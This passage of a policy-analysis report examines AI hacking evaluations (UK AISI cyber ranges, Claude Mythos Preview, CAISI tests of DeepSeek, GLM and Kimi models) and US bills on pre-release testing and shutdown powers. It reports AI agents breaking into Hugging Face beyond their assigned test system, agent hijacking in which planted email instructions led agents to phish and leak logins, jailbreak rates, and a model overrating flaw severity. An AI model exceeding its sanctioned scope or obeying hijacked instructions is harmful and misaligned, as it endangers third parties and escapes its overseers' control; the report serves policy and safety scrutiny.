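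Thanedar and Magaziner also used the campaign to criticize President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham had argued in his written testimony that the attackers "had to use our systems" because export controls had held back Chinese models, and that Anthropic could detect them only because they did so. He said that if China had enough chips to train equally good models, nobody in the United States would see the attacks coming. Coates agreed that American companies would then lose the ability to impose safeguards.

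The argument is plausible, but most of it is a forecast. The attackers used an American model on American infrastructure, so the campaign does not show what they could have done with exported chips. Chip controls also did not stop this state-backed group from using a leading model. Graham's claim that the group had no alternative depends on how good Chinese models were at hacking in 2025, and he gave the committee no test results comparing them with Claude.

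## Claude Mythos Preview and the US bills on testing before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected partners. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then found that the model could complete a long simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. In June President Trump signed an order on voluntary government testing, and in November two members of the House introduced a bill for compulsory reviews. The British tests were much closer to a real attack than the hacking puzzles of 2024, but the American politicians who wanted controls seldom cited the scores. They more often mentioned Anthropic's announcement or a break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July.

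### A network attack in 32 steps

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. A model has to explore the network, obtain passwords and move from machine to machine. The task has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

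UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in that range's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

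By May, UK AISI had tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least that favourable to the newer one would still occur about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the model had improved. GPT-5.5's score is arguably more important for policy, because it matched Anthropic's April result within weeks. Withholding one company's model does not keep the ability from the public for long if a competitor is that close behind.

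### Undefended networks

Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, the range requires a model to sustain a long operation. But UK AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access at the start. The range had no staff defending it and lacked common defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access to them. The institute could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It is now building test ranges with active monitoring and a live response to intruders.

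The test may also understate what a determined attacker could do. UK AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens of text, but performance was still improving at that limit, and a well-funded group could use more. It is unclear from the published results whether the lack of defenders or the token limit distorts the score more, though defenders would probably matter a great deal at a bank or a power company.

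UK AISI itself advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems properly and keep logs. The advice follows quite directly from the test, since the ranges resemble organisations that have neglected these things. It also requires no decision about whether to restrict AI models.

### How fast the ability is growing

UK AISI's growth estimates are doubling times for the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not specify what was doubling in the growth estimate it gave in 2025.

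In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means multiplying by about 2.8 each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means multiplying by nearly 6 each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. UK AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of faster growth.

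Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI derives from METR's separate tests of software tasks. The measurements of the newest models are much less reliable. UK AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer show where the model starts to fail. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the longest tasks.

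These figures come from self-contained tasks that are even simpler than the ranges. UK AISI warns that they do not predict when AI will reach any particular threshold or how it will perform against defended systems. The figures still support regular testing, because a government that tested models only once a year would be relying on badly outdated results.

### Anthropic's claims about real software

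Anthropic's strongest claims concerned real programs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In a test on flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

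An unknown flaw is better evidence than a benchmark question in one respect, because the model can't have memorised the answer. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. This is the closest they come to claiming uplift, but it is an anecdote about professional engineers, with no comparison group.

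In April, more than 99% of the flaws had not been repaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore published only digital fingerprints of some of its findings, which will later let outsiders confirm that it had them at the time. Until then, readers mostly have to take the company's word for the flaws it has not described.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave further results from the programme of the same name, in which about 50 partners used the model to check their own software. Together, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those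 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

### What outsiders confirmed

The outside reviews support the claim that most of the serious-looking reports were real flaws. They give less support to Anthropic's severity ratings, which have looked worse as more people have checked them. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, more than a third of the reports it had rated high or critical had not received that rating on review. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings again in September, using flaws that the software's maintainers had also assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The samples and judges differ between these comparisons, but it seems fairly clear that the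 model exaggerates severity.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He found that after nearly five months, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of its 26,153 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings. For these reasons, he doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of checked findings were real.

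The low number of repairs only weakly supports that doubt. Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of its findings to anyone who could fix them, because people have to check each one first, and Anthropic says some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. The withdrawals and inconsistent totals are more serious problems. Garrity still calls AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, so he objects more to how the findings were counted than to the claim that AI can find flaws.

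Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) stressed that the vulnerability was "singular". According to Garrity, the model reported five problems, of which three were false alarms and one was a harmless bug. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort then found 18 more flaws in curl, all of low or medium severity. The episode suggests that the model can raise false alarms and miss real problems, at least in a program that experts have already examined closely.

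In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against his claim about other models. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But the two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. UK AISI's tests can't settle the argument either, because breaking into a network is a different task from finding new flaws in source code.

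Outsiders have confirmed that the model finds real flaws in important software, but not that it has found as many severe ones as Anthropic estimated. For security policy, the harder question is whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first. The slow repairs make that worry more credible, because even after a defender finds a flaw, anyone else who finds it can exploit it until it is fixed.

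### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models for cybersecurity as well as biology. It first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it said that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it made Astra its first model rated at that level. OpenAI went from being unable to rule out a level to assigning it in less than a month, whereas the same change in its biology ratings took more than a year.

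OpenAI's 2025 framework defines Critical partly by the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. UK AISI's ranges are undefended, so a high score on them would not be enough to justify that rating. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI itself decided how dangerous the model was and which precautions were sufficient. This was legal, but people who want compulsory reviews object to the arrangement.

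### From a demonstration to an executive order

Anthropic showed Mythos to members of the House Committee on Homeland Security in May. ExecutiveGov describes the session as one of the first live demonstrations for Congress, meant to show how AI can find software flaws. A demonstration can convince people that a model has an ability, but the company chooses the example, and the audience can't see how often the model fails.

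In November, House Republicans introduced four bills that the committee presented as a response to AI-driven cyber threats. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, and another would help federal agencies control the AI agents on their own networks. The other two concern the responsibilities and staffing of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none of the bills would require testing models before release. They still fit the demonstration fairly well, since faster discovery of flaws is a good reason to improve defences.

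Calls to vet the models themselves had already begun. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported on 11 May that the White House was "grappling with the implications" of Mythos. On the same day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to pass a security review to qualify for government contracts. The group wanted CAISI, which already tested models from five companies under voluntary agreements, to develop compulsory requirements.

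President Trump chose a voluntary system when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

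*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. UK AISI estimates that the length of task a leading model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. This suggests that a month's delay would leave a developer only slightly behind, but a three-month delay might hurt it commercially.

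The order gives test results a more direct role than any of the bills that followed, because a benchmark will determine which models the order covers. Keeping the benchmark secret may stop developers from training their models on its questions, but outsiders will also be unable to check whether the threshold makes sense.

Supporters of stronger rules criticised the order for being voluntary. In California Insider, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI predicted that the next models would pose "even bigger threats to our country than Mythos". Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the White House's answer in its opening section, which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". This argument is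 about regulation slowing innovation, and it would apply whatever Mythos could do.

### Putting CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI without legislation, so a president could abolish it. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to give it a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) shows that the disagreement was about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the up to $10 million Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need.

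Roll Call's account of the debate mentions no test result, and the case for the bill hardly depends on one. The government should measure AI hacking ability if it is growing as fast as UK AISI estimates, and a public body with enough staff could check those estimates if critics think they are exaggerated. People on both sides therefore have a reason to support the bill, which may be why it got through committee without opposition. The bill leaves open what the government should do about a bad result.

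### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a broader draft called the Great American AI Act two days after the June order. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and hire licensed auditors. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Trahan said that the threats from AI "are here and growing by the day", but the article cites no test or incident to support this.

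The draft led to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Suspension would therefore require a finding of danger, which a high benchmark score alone would not establish.

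The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the earlier draft among industry, civil society and labour groups. The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting, which could limit successors to California's SB 53. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, argued that fifty sets of rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. Better evidence about AI hacking wouldn't resolve this dispute, since both sides accept that somebody should regulate developers.

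### Compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

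Rep. Josh Gottheimer had used Mythos to argue for compulsory reviews on the day of the June order. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction but said that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". According to another copy of the statement, he took from the Mythos announcement that "good actors" would cooperate with the government, and warned that other companies might not. Because this argument is about how companies behave, it would be sound even if Schneier were right about the model's abilities, provided that some company eventually builds a dangerous model and doesn't want to share it.

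When Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September, he spoke of "warning signs flashing red", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He named no test in the remarks it quotes. For context, the article cites the July break-in and a call by Dario Amodei to slow AI development. In November Gottheimer added that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is plausible for hacking, because the NSA knows more about real attacks and defences than most testers do. That knowledge could help with the gap in UK AISI's ranges.

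The main counterargument, made in the June order, is that compulsory approval would hold back American companies. The bill's deadline partly answers this, since a slow agency could not block a release indefinitely. Deciding what counts as a new model is harder. The bill would require another review after "substantial modifications", but UK AISI found that one version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower and a later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer might regard such an update as routine, and nobody would know that the model's abilities had changed until someone tested it again.

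### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had not intended them to attack a real company.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* says that they cited the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20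 million a day.

UK AISI's ranges show what a model can do when testers tell it to attack a simulated network. In the Hugging Face breach, agents went beyond the system they were supposed to be working on and OpenAI's precautions failed to stop them, which a range score does not measure. That failure is more relevant to a law about keeping control of AI systems than another successful run on a range. But one breach can't show how often such failures happen, or whether a government order would have arrived in time to help.

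As worded, the bill would also probably not have applied to the breach that its sponsors used to justify it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. An NSA review before release might not have helped either, because the model was still in internal testing. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering such a breach, since its emergency orders could apply to development and internal use.

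### Scores, incidents and the position in December

Incidents seem to have influenced legislators more than test scores did, at least on shutdown powers and reporting. The Kill Switch Act appeared within two days of the disclosure, although Lieu and Moran may well have had a draft ready. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, and that House members have formed an AI safety caucus with Moran as a co-chair. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the next Congress to focus on cybersecurity, partly because of recent breaches by AI agents.

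The demand for testing before release predates the breach, so the breach can't explain it. Gottheimer was calling for compulsory sharing of dangerous models seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and the executive order and the vote on CAISI also came earlier. Mythos had more influence on the demand, but mainly through Anthropic's account of real software flaws and its decision to withhold the model. Politicians can understand a company giving up sales more easily than a model finishing 3 of 10 simulated attacks, and they may find it more persuasive. But it is weaker evidence of the model's abilities, because a company's caution also reflects its own judgement and interests.

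| Measure | What it would do | What supporters cite | Latest reported step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Concern about Mythos | Signed 2 June |
| CAISI bill | Give the testing body a basis in law | The amount of work CAISI has to do | Approved by the House science committee, 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders | Growing threats, in general terms | Pending in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
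| American AI Security Act | Require NSA review before release | Mythos and other "warning signs" | Referred to two House committees in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Allow the government to order a shutdown | The July breach | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants a vote on his before then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and voters' worries about AI and data centres played a large part in the campaign. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help his bill more than any new test result. But Trump could still veto it, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, its Republican co-author.

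## Tests of Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did well enough against American models to worry members of Congress. Politicians, officials and companies have since used test results to argue that Chinese models are unsafe to use, that they lag behind American ones, and that they make dangerous abilities available to anyone. These arguments depend on different tests and lead to different policies.

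| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Policy it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are unsafe to use | Tests of hijacking, censorship and data handling, on the version people actually use | Bans on government use, warnings to businesses |
| Chinese models lag behind American ones | The same benchmarks for both, under similar conditions | Keeping or dropping chip controls |
| Chinese models give anyone dangerous abilities | Ability tests with safeguards removed, and uplift studies | Faster work by defenders, limits on publishing models |

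The arguments also conflict, because a model that trails far behind others is a poor choice for a business but less useful to an attacker too.

### The first tests of R1

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a podcast interview in February 2025 that DeepSeek had done worse than practically any other developer on one of his company's safety tests. The test checked whether a model would give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find with a search engine. Amodei said nothing had stopped DeepSeek's model from giving out such information, though he did not think the model was dangerous yet. He gave no score, so outsiders couldn't tell how much worse it had done than American models, or whether its answers were correct.

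Researchers at the technology company Cisco tested R1 with 50 harmful requests from a public collection, and it refused none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to refuse 26% of the requests, but Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed to refuse 96%. Cisco's comparison is therefore better evidence of a difference between developers than between countries.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 1 August 2025, seven senators wrote that R1 produced potentially harmful content at higher rates than comparable American models (Office of Sen. Young, 2025). They cited a Wall Street Journal reporter who had got R1 to write instructions for a biological attack and a social media campaign encouraging teenage girls to harm themselves. The senators thought it "probable" that DeepSeek had not tested R1 thoroughly before release. The reporter's experience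 is good evidence that R1's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show that the attack instructions would have worked, and the senators mention no expert who checked them.

The senators also cited the security firm Wiz, which had found a DeepSeek database open to the public. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. This was a serious lapse by DeepSeek, but a business that runs R1 on its own servers would not have had its chats in that database.

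The senators then asked mainly whether Chinese models contained backdoors, whether applications built on them sent American data to China or its military, and whether Chinese developers had obtained restricted chips or broken the terms of use of American models. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests can't help answer these questions, which require network monitoring, intelligence and customs records.

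### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI, the federal testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered such evaluations in July, before the senators wrote. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies.

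The security tests included agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details.

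*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives more of the underlying rates, and the table combines them with NIST's.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes after a hijacking attempt | 37% (R1) | 4% |
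| Repeated misleading Chinese state narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
| Solved hacking puzzles on Cybench | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Fixed real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63% to 67% |

The hijacking result is the best evidence that these models were unsafe to use, because the victim is an ordinary customer who has done nothing wrong. The jailbreak result matters to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but much less to one whose staff use the model for routine work. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading narratives as American ones on political questions. The figures for V3.1 alone are about twice the American rate in English and four to six times in Chinese, so an American business would encounter the problem less often than the fourfold figure suggests.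 The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS.

### What the comparison left out

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the model itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to Ticong. That is the right choice for judging what a business would get if it hosted the model. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 can't be downloaded, so CAISI had to test them through online services, where a company can add filters outside the model. Part of the difference in jailbreak rates could therefore come from such filters, which anyone hosting DeepSeek could also add.

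The fairest American comparison for R1 is gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. NIST's summary combines the American jailbreak results into a single figure for unnamed "reference models". Ticong reports a range of 5% to 12% for American models. If gpt-oss was in that group, its safeguards resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's, and being open-weight would not be a good excuse for R1's weaker safeguards.

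CAISI also could not use its tests to answer the senators' question about data flowing to China, because it ran the files on its own machines. Tests run that way would not detect where the DeepSeek app sent users' chats.

In December 2025 CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks of ability for most of the same models, and the pattern looked rather different from the one for safeguards. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, by 33.5 points on Cybench but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 on three, all in science or mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss on six, while gpt-oss did better on the other two, both of which test hacking.

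DeepSeek's models also improved quickly. R1 solved 16.7% of the Cybench tasks, and V3.1, released about seven months later, solved 40%.

### Lutnick's reading and the replies

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His first claim is fair for hacking and software engineering but wrong for general knowledge, where the scores were nearly equal. He also left out that DeepSeek's V3.1 outscored the only open-weight American model in the group.

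His second statement goes well beyond the tests. CAISI had examined three models from one company, and "foreign AI" would include models from France, Canada or South Korea. The hijacking results support a narrower warning about DeepSeek's 2025 models, which is more useful to a business.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models being easier to subvert. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) draws attention to the official term "adversary AI".

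CAISI's evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. According to iHLS, CAISI had matched the models by performance, not size. That comparison makes sense for a customer paying for an online service, but it is of little use to a university that already owns the machines. CAISI (2026) later tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but found it cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

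Chinese developers have also responded by changing the models. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is true, it would help businesses that choose the safer version, but anyone can still download the original.

CAISI's conclusions call for some care because its duties give it an interest in finding that American models are better. The executive branch has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of both assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its measurements have held up fairly well so far, partly because British testers with no such duty have reached similar results on hacking.

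### Kimi, GLM and a newer DeepSeek

CAISI's later evaluations contradict any simple claim about Chinese models as a group. The first was of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On political questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures aren't comparable with those for V3.1.

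In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one number with a method adapted from school testing, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The model's chance of solving the task depends on the difference between the two scores. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that on a task V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI estimated the lag by working out when the best American models had been at V4 Pro's level.

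According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because a developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well.

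The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its security results were much better than DeepSeek's had been. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Attacks that an automated system kept refining eventually worked better, and the closed American models withstood more of those.

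GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack on a known software flaw. Its safeguards apparently responded more to how a request was worded than to what the work could be used for. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so these results do not show whether the answers were correct.

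CAISI explains its test conditions more clearly here than NIST's summary did in 2025. In the safeguard tests, American models had the same filters as their public versions, while Chinese models had no safeguards beyond their own training, as they would if somebody hosted them privately. This is a fair way to compare what an ordinary user of each would get, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse. For the ability tests, CAISI switched off the American companies' filters.

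Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder gives an average of about 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

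In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones, the undefended simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

### How far behind?

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

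The institute used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and its longer simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was released, so seven months underestimates how far V4 Pro was behind the frontier on long attacks.

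| Estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, on V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, on V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, on V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | All subjects combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | About 4 months |
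| UK AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI puts the gap for open models in general at about four months, using a generous definition of catching up. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of UK AISI gave a figure of five to seven months in June. These numbers do not really conflict, because each depends on the task, the model and what counts as catching up. Politicians can therefore find a respectable source whether they want to argue that the gap is small or large.

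Kimi K3's results give different estimates of how far China is behind, depending on the measure. The gap is three months if measured by first success, since Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with Mythos Preview's original three, but the difference could be chance: if the two models were equally good, a result at least that unfavourable to Kimi K3 would occur about 29% of the time. Average progress suggests a gap of five months, because Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The best American models had by then reached an average of 28.5.

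UK AISI warned that it tested only hacking, so "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", and that its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the estimate of four to seven months correctly, but mentioned "cyber and biological" abilities together when it explained why removable safeguards matter. A reader could easily assume that UK AISI had tested both.

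The gap mainly gives defenders time to prepare. If the best closed models can find a type of flaw today, a hospital or bank has perhaps four to seven months before someone can do similar work with a model that nobody monitors. The lower price of open-weight models makes preparation more urgent. At advertised rates, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although the extra attempts would help little if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

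### Dangerous biology

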